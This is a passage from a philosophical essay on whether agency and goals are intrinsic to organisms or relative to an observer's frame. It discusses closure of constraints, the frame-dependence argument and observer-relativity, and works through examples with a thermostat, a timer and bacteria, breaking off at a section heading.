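Matter and energy constantly pass through the cell, but its processes form a closed loop. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, credit the psychologist Jean Piaget with seeing that organisms combine this openness and closure. They also point out that a loop isn't enough to distinguish cells from everything else. The water cycle is also a loop, in which clouds produce rain, rain feeds rivers, rivers fill lakes, and lake water evaporates to form clouds.

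Their solution is to distinguish processes from *constraints*. A constraint channels a process but stays unchanged while the process runs. A slope constrains a ball that rolls down it, and an enzyme constrains a chemical reaction, which it speeds up without being consumed. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had drawn a similar distinction. He wrote a reaction as *f*: *A* → *B*, where *A* is the starting material, *B* is the product and *f* is the enzyme. For Rosen, a material system is an organism if and only if it produces every such *f* itself.

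Constraints also allow a system to do work. In a heat engine, the cylinder and piston turn the expansion of hot gas into motion, and without them the heat would disperse. The engine doesn't make its own piston, but a cell uses some of the work it does to rebuild the constraints that made the work possible. Mossio and Bich take the idea of this cycle from the biologist Stuart Kauffman.

*Closure of constraints* means that each constraint in a set channels a process that helps maintain another, and each depends on another in the set. A much simplified cell needs only three constraints.

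| Constraint | What it channels | What this helps to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane | Movement of molecules in and out | Ribosomes, which need a supply of ingredients |
| Ribosomes | Assembly of proteins | Enzymes that make lipids |
| Enzymes that make lipids | Production of lipids | Membrane |

If the enzymes stop working, the membrane deteriorates and the ingredients leak out. The ribosomes can then no longer make new enzymes, and the cell disintegrates.

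### From closure to a norm

Mossio and Bich derive norms from this loop. A cell's constraints decay, so the cell exists only as long as its activity keeps rebuilding them. Mossio and Bich identify the cell's goal with its conditions of existence, which are also norms the cell can fail to meet. The *function* of a part is what it contributes to closure. A heart has the function of pumping blood because the circulation maintains the body, which maintains the heart. The sound of the heartbeat contributes nothing to this, so making it is not a function. A heart that pumps too weakly is failing at its function, whether or not a doctor examines it.

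In their 2009 definition, Barandiaran and colleagues reach a similar result by identifying the system with a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The system's norms come from the ways it could lose its ability to sustain itself. The danger need not be immediate, since an organism can respond to a slight imbalance long before that imbalance threatens its life.

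Death is also a state into which a system settles, so attractors could not distinguish it from life. Closure can, because only a living cell's constraints maintain one another. An observer who looks for closure therefore has a reason to count the system as continuing to exist only while the cell is alive.

It is less clear how much of an "ought" this gives us. A cell's enzymes must make lipids if the cell is to go on existing, but a sandcastle must also stay dry to go on existing, and nobody thinks that a sandcastle has norms. Unlike the sandcastle, the cell keeps itself in existence by its own activity, which is a good reason to judge that activity by whether it does so. But someone could accept this description and still deny that the cell has a purpose, as Maturana and Varela did. They held that autopoietic systems have no goals and that talk of purpose is at most an aid to investigation.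 Mossio and Bich object that this view obscures how organisms differ from other systems, but the difference could be real without being a difference in purpose.

### Thermostats, rivers and flames

The thermostat is the easiest case to exclude because it lacks closure. Its switching doesn't rebuild its switch, and its parts stay as they are if someone takes it apart. Feedback alone can't exclude it, since feedback works the same way whether a designer chose the target or an organism's survival depends on it.

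This also counts against treating the thermostat, heater and room as one system that exists only near 20°C. The heater survives a cold night, so the parts don't depend on the condition that is supposed to keep the whole in existence.

Mossio and Bich exclude the water cycle because it doesn't produce its own constraints. The slope of the ground determines where a river flows. The river may deepen its bed, but the water cycle would continue even if the river didn't.

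Flames and hurricanes are harder to classify. A candle flame keeps itself hot enough to burn, vaporises the wax that fuels it, and creates air currents that bring in oxygen and carry away waste. The philosopher Mark Bickhard concluded that it maintains itself. Other researchers argue that the surroundings fully determine such patterns, and that only an observer sees self-determination in them. Mossio and Bich regard the question as unsettled, although they have sided with Bickhard elsewhere. They accept that if he is right, flames have a purpose of their own. That purpose would be minimal, because a flame has only one constraint, its overall pattern, instead of several that maintain one another. For the same reason, its parts would have no functions.

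A flame also seems to meet the first half of the 2009 definition, since its burning, melting and air currents would each stop without the others. It fails the second half, which requires a system to adjust its interactions with its environment in ways that help maintain it. A flame short of oxygen just burns lower, and a hurricane goes where the winds carry it. So there is a good case that neither is an agent, but a weaker case that neither has its own standard of viability.

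### What inside the system sets the standard?

Closure identifies a standard but does not explain how a system uses it. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) try to explain this through *internal coarse-graining*. Observers usually decide which differences between states to ignore, but they argue that a system can do this too. A bacterium's swimming, for instance, depends on how many food molecules reach its receptors, not on which ones. The resulting large-scale variables then limit what the small parts do, without any new physical force.

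Horibe and Suzuki separate these variables from those an observer uses, and define two gaps. The *internal gap* is the difference between the state the system's organisation anticipates and the state that follows. The system can use this difference to correct itself. The *external gap* is the difference between the system's own dynamics and the observer's as-if model of them. To detect the external gap, an experimenter would change the environment and check whether the system reorganises itself to preserve its metabolism in ways that no fixed model of its goals predicts.

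The main example is *E. coli*, which switches off genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually comes before a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed this pattern, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. But evolution happens over generations, so the experiment shows that a population changed, not that any one bacterium revised its own organisation.

Internal coarse-graining limits the observer's freedom. An experimenter can replace one food molecule with another of the same kind and confirm that the bacterium swims as before. But this doesn't separate organisms from devices, since the metal strip in a thermostat also responds to temperature rather than to the path of each molecule. Horibe and Suzuki say that the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms control the steam valve, has no internal coarse-graining because its parts are directly coupled. That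 is hard to accept, because the angle of the arms depends on the engine's speed and hardly at all on molecular detail. Their theory relies mostly on a different requirement, that the system's constraints come from its own activity and not from a designer. They also concede that the information measures they would use "remain external evaluations".

For López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, closure is not enough for agency. They distinguish four conditions:

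- autonomy: the system regenerates its own constraints;
- goal-directedness: its activity favours its viability;
- agency: it adjusts its dealings with the environment in anticipation of what may happen;
- open-endedness: it can rebuild the variables and norms that define its future viability.

Anticipation matters because constraints act, decay and regenerate at different speeds, so what a cell does now affects which constraints it will have later. One of the measurable signs López-Díaz and Gershenson propose is anticipatory adjustment. An experimenter could test for it by warming *E. coli* without removing the oxygen. If the bacteria still switched off respiration, they would be responding to what warmth usually predicts. Another sign is "semantic closure", in which coded instructions help build the machinery that reads them, as DNA does when it codes for the proteins that copy it. If an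 organism also meets the condition of open-endedness and can change its own norms, an observer who has correctly identified its viable set today may be wrong about it later.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, place the source of goals in a second level of laws inside the agent. The lower level consists of physical states *x*, such as neural activity. These determine functions *X* and *Y* at the higher level. The system has a goal in the form of an equation, such as *XY* = *YX*, which means that applying the two functions in either order gives the same result. The difference between the two sides is an error, and feedback reduces it by changing *x*. A sequence of symbols *c* specifies the equation, and changes by a rule of its own. Leaving out the other variables, the model is

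*x*<sub>t+1</sub> = *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub>, error under *c*<sub>t</sub>)

*c*<sub>T+1</sub> = *P*(*c*<sub>T</sub>)

Ohmura and colleagues identify *P* with the "I" that initiates actions. The corresponding experiment would change only *c* and check whether the physical states then move to satisfy the new equation. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this in a brain or how a system comes to have meaningful goals.

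These equations don't connect the goals with staying alive. A heating system could keep the kitchen as warm as the hall by day and the bedroom as warm as the study by night, with a built-in timer that switches between the two. It seems to fit the model, although an engineer chose both goals and set the timer. The division into two sets of laws also depends on which variables the observer lists. Something physical in the brain has to store *c*, and an observer who includes it among the physical states can describe the whole system with one larger rule.

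### Choosing the timescale

Closure depends on a description too, because whether something is a constraint depends on the timescale. An enzyme may speed up a reaction that takes a thousandth of a second, while the cell takes hours to break down the enzyme and replace it. Someone who watches for one second will see an enzyme that seems to need nothing from the cell. Someone who tracks only the flow of matter over several days will see molecules enter and leave, but nothing that persists and channels the others. López-Díaz and Gershenson likewise note that a structure's causal role can change with the scale and with what the researcher wants to explain.

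A defender can reply that the observer chooses how long to watch, but not how long the reaction takes or the enzyme lasts. Watching for only a second therefore provides no evidence against closure. This reply seems right for a single cell.

It works less well when there are several closed systems to choose from. Mossio and Bich accept that closure holds both for an animal and for the cells in its body, and they don't object in principle to extending it to ecosystems. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for self-sustaining networks of habits and patterns of neural activity. A smoking habit, for example, might sustain itself through the cravings that lead to the next cigarette, while it damages the smoker's lungs. Smoking that cigarette would then satisfy the habit's norm but violate the organism's. Both norms might be intrinsic, but we can't say whether smoking it was a success until we specify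 which system we mean.

### Organisms that die to reproduce

The male antechinus, a small marsupial, mates so frantically in the breeding season that it develops anaemia, liver damage and internal bleeding, and dies soon afterwards. Males kept away from females live longer. If the animal's own standard is to persist, mating fails that standard badly. In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2024) use this example to argue that we can't judge whether a behaviour is adaptive by whether it seems to benefit the individual. We have to find out whether males that behave this way have more offspring than those that don't.

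One could reply by counting the parent and its offspring as a single organisation that continues through the generations, so that mating helps to maintain the system. But the individual male is also a closed system, and mating destroys it. Closure gives us no reason to judge mating by its effect on the lineage rather than its effect on the male.

Another reply is that survival isn't the only intrinsic norm. Barandiaran and colleagues say that norms may be only indirectly linked to vital needs, or may belong to another self-sustaining form of life, such as a psychological or cultural one. This reply fits the smoker better than the antechinus, whose urge to mate doesn't continue after it dies.

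Mossio and Bich's more general argument against deriving goals from evolution is that natural selection presupposes organisms that can already maintain themselves. That is true, since a male that starves before the breeding season leaves no offspring. But it shows only that an animal must survive for a while to reproduce, not that reproduction is for the sake of survival.

The good regulator theorem doesn't require survival to be the standard of viability. Virgo and colleagues suggest that continued existence could be one good set among others, and their proof works just as well if the good set consists of states in which the male has mated. Survival still has a special place in such a model, because a dead animal no longer follows the rule that the model assigns to it. An animal must therefore stay alive to pursue other goals, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert argued, but this doesn't make survival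 its highest goal.

### Does agency explain anything?

DiFrisco and Gawne object more broadly that biologists don't need a concept of agency that covers all organisms. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains. The other involves mental representations of goals, which only some animals with complex nervous systems have. They see nothing else shared by yeast, ferns and mammals that agency would explain.

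They also argue that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a goal. Animals reliably die and stay close to the ground, but neither is their goal. For a goal to explain anything, it would have to be linked to "some empirically detectable feature of the system" besides the outcomes of its behaviour. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and extending it to all of biology risks implying that every living thing has a hidden form of self-awareness.

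The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, answers that agency is something to be explained and not a rival to natural selection or mechanism. Nobody rejects the concept of photosynthesis because we can describe the same events as the absorption of light and the transfer of electrons. Natural selection produced eyes, but an explanation of vision also needs optics and neuroscience. Foxes have evolved to chase hares, but whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare depends on how hungry the fox is, how dangerous the chase looks and whether it has young to look after. Ball thinks that a theory of agency should explain how organisms weigh such factors and settle conflicts between goals. He agrees with DiFrisco and Gawne that some writers claim too much for agency, and that it is fair to ask how we can identify goals that an organism fails to reach.

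Ball is right that a history of selection doesn't explain how behaviour works. But biologists can study hunger and decision-making in foxes without a concept of agency that also covers ferns. The comparison with photosynthesis would be more convincing if biologists could identify agency as reliably as they identify photosynthesis.

Closure could help with this because it is a detectable feature of a system's organisation, and it explains why death isn't an animal's goal even though every animal reaches it. That partly meets DiFrisco and Gawne's demand, but they also want the concept to yield new predictions. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda sets two similar requirements for an account of agency, "causal-location" and "explanatory indispensability". Closure offers a way to meet the first, but Ball's examples don't establish the second. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels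 of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) make the more modest claim that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter, need less computation, and suggest hypotheses about how something works. These benefits go to whoever is explaining, so they don't show that the goal belongs to the organism.

### Where the two views part

Defenders of intrinsic norms can agree that an observer must choose variables and a timescale before finding closure, but they deny that the observer must also supply the standard of success.

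Suppose a brewer and a biologist describe the same vat of yeast using the same variables. The brewer counts the batch as a success if it produces enough alcohol, even though the alcohol eventually poisons the yeast, while the biologist counts it as a success if the yeast stays alive. The observer-relative view holds that both standards come from the observers, whereas the intrinsic view holds that the brewer's does but the biologist's comes from the yeast itself.

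No further experiment on the yeast will settle the disagreement, because both views are compatible with every measurement of it, including which of its processes rebuild which constraints. The disagreement is over whether a loop of this kind is enough to make survival the yeast's own standard. Even if it is, the observer must still choose a standard in cases like the antechinus, where closure in the individual favours one outcome and natural selection favours another.

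## The argument that agency as a whole is relative to a frame

The brewer and the biologist disagree about one of the choices in a frame, the standard of success. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that every condition for agency involves a choice of this kind, and they conclude that agency itself is relative to a frame. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system is an agent if and only if it is an individual, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal.
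2. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a commitment that the observer makes.
3. The choice of each commitment is arbitrary.
4. Therefore, whether a system is an agent is relative to these commitments, which together make up a frame.

They support step 2 one condition at a time. For individuality they cite Jiang's work on moving the boundary, and for goals they note that a reward that is always zero fits any behaviour.

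They compare a wall hit by a wrecking ball with a bird flapping its wings to explain what it means to be the source of an action. The wall seems not to be the source of its fall, because the energy came from the ball and its operator, although one could describe falling over as something the wall does. The bird's flapping seems to start in the bird. They add that causal experiments can identify different agents depending on which variables the experimenter lists.

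For adaptivity, they quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it is adaptive to. Suppose a vending machine gives crisps when a customer presses 1 and chocolate when they press 2. The machine adapts to its customers if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule linking buttons to snacks counts, because the same button always produces the same snack.

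Abel and colleagues describe the argument as purely philosophical. They offer no formal proof, though they suspect the field already has what it needs to construct one.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Steps 1 and 2 do imply a modest version of the conclusion, that nobody can establish that a system is an agent without first making the four commitments.

The stronger version is that whether a system counts as an agent changes with the commitments. A measurement can require a frame and still give the same result in every frame. Measuring the speed of light in a vacuum requires a frame of reference, for example, but observers moving steadily relative to one another all get the same answer. Abel and colleagues hold the stronger version, since they write that a system will count as having agency or not depending on how we define meaningful pursuit of a goal.

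The stronger version doesn't follow from the premises. For example, a mechanical figure on a town clock strikes a bell every hour, and we could agree that its goal is to mark the hours.

| Boundary | Source of its action? | Goal? | Adapts to its inputs? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the figure | No, the clockwork moves it | Yes | Yes, it strikes when the clockwork pushes it | No |
| Around the figure and the clockwork | Yes | Yes | No, nothing outside affects when it strikes | No |

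Two of the conditions depend on the boundary, but the figure isn't an agent, or part of one, under either boundary. An observer could draw a third boundary that also includes the person who winds and corrects the clock, and this larger system might well be an agent. So whether the verdict is relative depends on which frames we allow.

Agency varies between frames if at least one of the four conditions varies and all four hold together in some frame. The system is an agent in that frame, but not in a frame where the varying condition fails. If the four conditions never hold together, the system is not an agent in any frame, even if individual conditions vary. A system that is an agent in every frame meets all four conditions in every frame, so none of them varies.

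Abel and colleagues cannot guarantee a frame in which all four conditions hold by letting the observer make the favourable choice for each condition, because conditions can share a commitment and one commitment can limit another. The clock figure's source of action and its adaptivity both depend on the boundary, and the boundary that secures one rules out the other. The choice of a goal also limits what can count as adapting to it.

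The conclusion is also broader than the claims that support it. It is about any system, but the claims cover "nearly all" systems for boundaries and goals, "many" for adaptivity, and only some cases for the source of action. Even if the exceptions are rare, they might include people, who are the clearest examples of agents.

### Which choices change the answer?

When we draw a boundary around the thermostat alone, or around the thermostat, heater and room, we may only be choosing which system to ask about. Similarly, a bag may be over an airline's weight limit with a coat strapped to it and under the limit without the coat, but we wouldn't call its weight relative to an observer, because the two measurements are of different things. Abel and colleagues accept that a new boundary may give us a different agent, but reply that their argument doesn't rest on individuality alone.

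The wall example gives the second condition little support. An observer could count the wall as the source of its own fall by leaving the ball out of the variables, but would then wrongly expect the wall to fall even if the operator stopped the ball. This mistake is like treating an outside schedule as the system's own action.

The bird is a better example, because its energy came from the seeds it ate, which got it from the sun. The bird is the source of its flapping only if we stop tracing the energy back at the bird. Ohmura and colleagues describe the same difficulty inside a person. We can trace a movement back from the muscles to the motor neurons and then to the motor cortex, with no clear criterion for where to stop.

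Many rewards can fit the same behaviour, so behaviour alone is not enough evidence to identify a system's goal. The system may still have a particular goal, just as a thief has a motive even if a detective cannot tell whether it was money or revenge. The conclusion that goals are relative also requires that nothing else about the system, such as its internal organisation, could determine which goal it has. Defenders of intrinsic norms deny this.

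Zadeh's remark shows that "adaptive" is incomplete in the way "immune" is. We have to say what someone is immune to, but whether they are immune to measles doesn't depend on who is asking. Similarly, once we have specified temperature, we can warm the room to find out whether a thermostat adapts to it. The vending machine case is different. The two observers agree on what the machine responds to and how, but disagree about whether "adaptive" requires a change in the rule. They could end the dispute by using a separate word for each meaning.

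Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, require a change in the rule. They object to frame-dependence on the ground that it would make agency a property of perspective, so that it could no longer be an objective feature of a system. Velocity is a counterexample to that inference. Their own proposal sorts systems into three classes:

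- Class I: anyone who knows how the system works can recover the input from the output, apart from noise.
- Class II: the system transforms the input irreversibly, by a fixed rule.
- Class III: the rule itself changes as a result of the system's earlier activity.

Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough. This excludes ordinary thermostats, but the classification still depends on the observer's choices. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch the heating fully on or off, in Class II. If an observer records the exact temperature as the input, nobody can infer it from the heating being on, which suggests Class II. If the observer records only "too cold" or "warm enough", anyone can infer the input from the output, which suggests Class I.

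The line between Classes II and III can also depend on the observer. Suppose a thermostat learns when its owners get up. Its rule changes if the observer treats the learned times as part of the rule, but stays fixed if the observer treats them as part of its memory.

The argument doesn't need step 3, that the choices are arbitrary, to show that agency is relative. Abel and colleagues also weaken this step by referring to "plausible" boundaries and causal variables, which implies that others are implausible. Virgo and colleagues also hold that the observer supplies the goals and beliefs, but they say the choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns in the dynamics that make an interpretation possible are real.

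### Formal definitions of a frame

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, had already developed a mathematical theory of one part of a frame. Each of their frames divides the world into an agent and an environment, and the agent can choose freely between several acts. Because the theory assumes this freedom, it can help us compare the divisions but doesn't test whether any of them contains an agent in the fuller sense.

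Tsiokos comes closer to a complete definition. The observer specifies which states are safe, which outcomes and details to record, how far ahead to look, and what the system does to maintain itself. The system is an agent if it can stay safe from at least one state, if its actions make a difference to the outcome, and if its coarse-grained labels are stable. To test a label *x* for stability, we pick the unrecorded details at random, run the system for *τ* steps and note the most probable label, *E*(*x*). The label passes if a second round leaves the result unchanged:

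*E*(*E*(*x*)) = *E*(*x*)

In one of the simulated worlds, a label gives the system's position, its energy budget and the phase of a two-step cycle, but not whether the system is damaged. With *τ* = 2, every label passed when the system could repair itself and failed when it could not. With *τ* = 1, every label must fail even with repairs, because the phase always changes between the first round and the second. A system that met the other two requirements would therefore be an agent if we checked it every two steps, but not every step.

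The argument for relativity depends on cases like this, where the verdict as a whole changes with the frame. But we have a good reason to prefer one of the two frames. Tsiokos calls the failure at odd intervals trivial because the cycle alone produces it.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) define an agent relative to a utility function and a concept of rationality. A decision-maker qualifies if, whatever rules govern the rest of the system, its policy is one that this concept allows. Under "best response", for example, the policy must have the highest expected utility given those rules. They show that a group can fail to be a collective agent under best response but qualify under another concept. This result formally demonstrates that agency in their sense is relative, but their notion is narrower than the four conditions, and they do not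 claim that it covers everything philosophers mean by agency.

Their experiments also show how much an observer still has to discover after choosing a frame. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with a utility function of a fixed form. They compared the errors of these predictions with the errors from predicting that pollution would stay the same.

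| Voting method | Error when treating countries as agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for the costs they impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The observer used the same kind of description each time, but it worked for the first two voting methods and not for the third.

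### Translating between frames

Physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames. A comparable rule for agency would convert the verdict in one frame into the verdict in another. It might also identify invariants, which are facts about agency that hold in every frame. Nobody has yet provided a general rule of this kind. Some quantities, such as the expected return of a fixed policy in Jiang's examples, stay the same when the boundary changes, but they are not verdicts on agency.

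Jørgensen and colleagues prove a partial rule, which links a detailed model of a system to a coarser one. It applies when the coarse model correctly predicts the effects of the interventions that the two models share, and when every intervention in the coarse model corresponds to one in the detailed model. Suppose that a variable in the coarse model represents several parts of the detailed one. It cannot be a "non-trivial" agent, meaning one whose policy changes when the rest of the system does, if two conditions hold:

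- each of those parts has a fixed policy, whatever rules govern the rest of the system;
- the coarse model doesn't merge different values of the variable's direct causes.

A traffic light shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the light always turns green early for buses and never for cars, and an observer records both as "vehicles". If buses increase from 10% to 40% of the traffic, the light will seem to change its policy, because it will turn green early for 40% of vehicles instead of 10%. Merging causes can therefore make a system appear to adapt, although merging outcomes or actions cannot create empowerment.

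The rule only excludes agents and cannot establish that a system is one. Jørgensen and colleagues leave a more complete theory to future work.

It may be impossible to translate between some frames. *Agency under indefinite causality* (2025) treats agents in quantum theory as groupings of inputs and outputs, without assuming a fixed causal order. Once one grouping counts as an agent, others that are consistent with the process as a whole may no longer count as agents from its perspective, and the observers may be unable to compare their measurements. By contrast, two observers who disagree about a thermostat or a bacterium can still compare their records.

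### Do observers produce agents?

Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, argues that the concept of agency is closely tied to the observer and to how they frame the observation. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, takes the stronger position that "observers produce agents", so that agents themselves, and not only judgments about what counts as an agent, depend on observers.

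Her argument begins with physics. A goal-directed process takes many possible starting states to a few final ones, as when a football team gets the ball into the net from anywhere on the pitch. This lowers the entropy, or uncertainty, of whatever we are tracking. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so information about the starting state cannot disappear and must move into something we aren't tracking.

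Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass only from right to left, until all are on the left. With 100 molecules, each equally likely to start on either side, the uncertainty about which side each is on falls from 100 bits to 0. The demon's initially blank memory fills with 100 bits recording where each molecule started. An observer who tracks only the gas can say that it "wants" to shrink into the left chamber. For an observer who also tracks the demon, the total stays at 100 bits and there is no goal to attribute.

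On this view, any fall in entropy is enough for an observer to attribute a goal, even a trivial one such as a stone rolling to the valley floor from anywhere on the hillside. But Samengo adds that observers attribute purposes only when they cannot see where the order comes from or when its source would take too much effort to represent. They also stop when the attribution predicts badly. For example, if the demon does not work at weekends, "the gas wants to shrink" predicts the gas's behavior poorly on those days.

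She accepts that the tree of life would grow whether or not anyone interpreted it. In her view, observers only divide it into agents and judge how sophisticated those agents are.

That concession makes "produce" seem too strong. An observer can choose to follow the gas and ignore the demon, but the gas itself becomes more ordered whether or not anyone makes that choice. Samengo compares observers to photographers, who choose which plane to bring into focus, but that choice shapes the picture without creating the objects in it.

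### Stones and paperweights

The philosopher John Searle's distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative features helps to separate these positions. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he calls a feature intrinsic if it exists independently of anyone's attitudes, and observer-relative if it exists only because of the attitudes of observers or users. For example, a stone used as a paperweight is intrinsically a stone, but it is a paperweight only relative to observers or users. His rough test is whether the feature could have existed if there had never been any sentient beings.

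Observer-relative features can still be matters of fact. An object is a screwdriver only because people make it or use it as one, but whether it is a screwdriver isn't just a matter of opinion.

A feature can depend on a frame without being observer-relative in this sense. The Moon had a speed relative to the Earth before anyone existed to measure it. Agency could likewise be intrinsic in Searle's sense even if Abel and colleagues are right that it is relative to a frame. Samengo, by contrast, treats being an agent as observer-relative, like being a paperweight.

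For Searle, attitudes are intrinsic to whoever has them. A person's desire for coffee doesn't depend on how anyone else describes them, so at least some goals are not relative to an observer. Someone who accepts Dennett's account of Ella, in which her beliefs depend partly on who interprets her, would reject this.

Searle grants less to organisms without minds, since he holds that functions are always observer-relative, even in biology. He accepts as intrinsic facts that the heart pumps blood and that this helps the animal survive, but he thinks we call pumping its function only because we value survival. If we valued glorifying God with thumping noises above all else, the noisiest heart would be the best. Mossio and Bich would answer that circulation maintains the heart and the noise doesn't, whatever we value. Searle could accept this causal fact and still deny that it makes pumping the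 heart's purpose.

### Who observes the observer?

If agents exist only for observers, we need to know what makes something an observer. Samengo says that recognising goal-directed behaviour is itself goal-directed. An observer would then be an agent and would need another observer to make it one, which starts a regress.

Barandiaran and colleagues support their regress argument about boundaries with a passage from Jonas. People give an artefact its identity by remembering and agreeing on what it is. Jonas argues that their own identity can't be given to them in the same way, because they must already have it to give the artefact one.

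One reply is that observers need not be agents. *Heads or Tails* (2025) defines an observer as a causal model of the thing observed, together with probabilities for its situation and for possible interventions, and a function that translates detailed states into coarser ones. The definition includes no goals, and the observer need not be human.

But something has to make the model represent that thing. If a column of mercury represents temperature only because someone reads it that way, the regress starts again. A defender could require only a correlation, which needs no reader, but then a tree whose rings vary with rainfall would also be an observer.

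*Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (2026), which concerns experiments on the role of observers in quantum theory, sets a higher standard. It counts a system as an observer only if the system can acquire information and use it to determine what it does next, and so functions as an agent. This doesn't fully restore the regress, because "agent" here means a function from sequences of inputs to actions, which doesn't need a goal or anyone to supply one.

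A second reply follows from Searle's view that mental states are intrinsic. Conscious observers have purposes of their own, so the regress ends with them. This works if Searle is right about minds, but it requires giving up the claim that all agents depend on observers.

Samengo considers whether the chain might end in a loop. She conjectures that a brain creates a self much as it attributes agency to other things, so that the self is both observer and observed. She doubts that calling this a loop explains it, and says her account is unfinished here. The loop is less puzzling if the brain exists first as a physical process and counts as an agent only once it models itself. But then the brain is an observer before it is an agent, so this reply depends on the first.

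The simplest reply is that something can be true relative to a frame that nobody has adopted. The Moon has a speed relative to the Earth even when nobody is using the Earth as a reference frame. Likewise, a bacterium could be an agent relative to a certain boundary and standard of success even if nobody had ever thought of that boundary or standard. No observer is needed, so the regress never begins. Abel and colleagues can give this reply because their claim is about frames, but Samengo could give it only by abandoning the claim that observers produce agents.

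## The stone, the thermostat and the bacterium under different choices

If a bacterium is an agent relative to some frames and not others, we need to know which frames those are. A verdict is less secure if it changes between two sensible frames than if it changes only under an odd one. We can check which is the case by applying the same test to the stone, the thermostat and the bacterium while varying the interface, the viability criterion and the timescale.

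The test is a version of the scrambling measure in which the observer replaces what the system senses with random values that occur in the same proportions as the real ones. If the system's viability doesn't fall, the system fails the adaptivity condition. A system that passes still has to meet the other conditions for agency.

### The thermostat

Suppose a room's temperature takes whole values from 1 to 5. At each step it rises by 1 if the heater is on and falls by 1 if the heater is off, within those limits. The sensor then reads the new temperature. The thermostat turns the heater on at 2 or below, turns it off at 4 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it was. The five temperatures and two heater settings give ten combined states, and each leads to exactly one next state.

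| Temperature now | Next state if the heater is on | Next state if the heater is off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (on, 2) | (on, 1) |
| 2 | (on, 3) | (on, 1) |
| 3 | (off, 4) | (on, 2) |
| 4 | (off, 5) | (off, 3) |
| 5 | (off, 5) | (off, 4) |

From any starting state, the system enters the cycle (on, 3), (off, 4), (off, 3), (on, 2) within two steps and repeats it forever.

Let the viable set be all states with temperatures from 2 to 4. By Virgo and colleagues' definition, the thermostat is a good regulator because the cycle never leaves this set. The other two states in the set, (on, 4) and (off, 2), lead directly out of it. The cycle is therefore the only regulating set, and the observer has no choice about which beliefs to attribute. When the heater is on, the thermostat believes that the temperature is 2 or 3, and when the heater is off, it believes that the temperature is 3 or 4.

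If only a temperature of 3 counts as viable, the thermostat fails, as would any other device, because a room at 3 always heats to 4 or cools to 2. If 2 and 3 both count, the thermostat still fails, but now because of how it works. It lets the room reach 4, while one that switched off at 3 would succeed.

In normal operation, the sensor reports 2 a quarter of the time, 3 half the time and 4 a quarter of the time. If the readings are scrambled, so that the sensor reports these values at random in the same proportions, the heater switches with a probability of ¼ at each step, whatever the temperature. In the long run, the room is then between 2 and 4 only 3/7 of the time (about 43%), compared with 100% in normal operation, so the thermostat passes the test.

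It fails if the observer stops after one step, because the heater's present setting has already determined the next temperature. A false reading can't affect the temperature until the second step. After two steps, the room has a 62.5% chance of being in range.

Observing the thermostat too rarely also hides what it does. Its cycle takes four steps, so an observer who checks the room every fourth step always finds the same temperature and heater setting, and could reasonably conclude that nothing is happening.

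#### A coarser sensor

A thermostat can work with two readings instead of five. Suppose its sensor reports only "4 or above" or "below 4", and the heater goes off after the first and on after the second. Once the room is at 3 with the heater on, its temperature alternates between 3 and 4. The temperature varies less than before, although the heater switches at every step. Random readings would reduce the time in range from 100% to 60%, so this thermostat passes too.

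Building a coarser sensor is different from describing the original thermostat more coarsely. If an observer merges the original readings 1, 2 and 3 into "below 4", a heater that is off when the reading is "below 4" will sometimes stay off and sometimes come on. The exact temperature determines which happens, but the observer has left it out, so the thermostat seems to act partly at random or to have a hidden memory.

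#### A timer that does the same job

Suppose a timer replaces the thermostat and turns the heater on and off at alternate steps. If the room starts at 3 with the heater on, it alternates between 3 and 4 without any sensor. The timer is also a good regulator, and if we use its largest regulating set, we attribute the same beliefs to it as to the thermostat. These beliefs are non-trivial because they differ between "on" and "off". The timer therefore meets even the stricter requirement that every interpretation be non-trivial, although it responds to nothing.

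The two devices behave differently when a window is open. Suppose the temperature then stays constant while the heater is on and falls by 1 each step the heater is off. The thermostat leaves the heater on and keeps the room at 2 or 3. The timer keeps switching the heater on and off, so the temperature reaches 1 within five steps.

The result also depends on which information the observer scrambles. Suppose the observer leaves the readings alone and scrambles only which heater setting goes with which temperature at the start. A quarter of the rooms then begin at 4 with the heater on or at 2 with it off, and leave the range at the next step. The thermostat brings them back one step later, while the timer lets them swing between 4 and 5, or between 1 and 2, for as long as it runs. After three steps, the initial match is worth nothing to the thermostat's room and ¼ to the timer's. The timer is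 therefore the better candidate for agency by the measure of stored information, but only because it can't correct a bad start.

#### The room or the device

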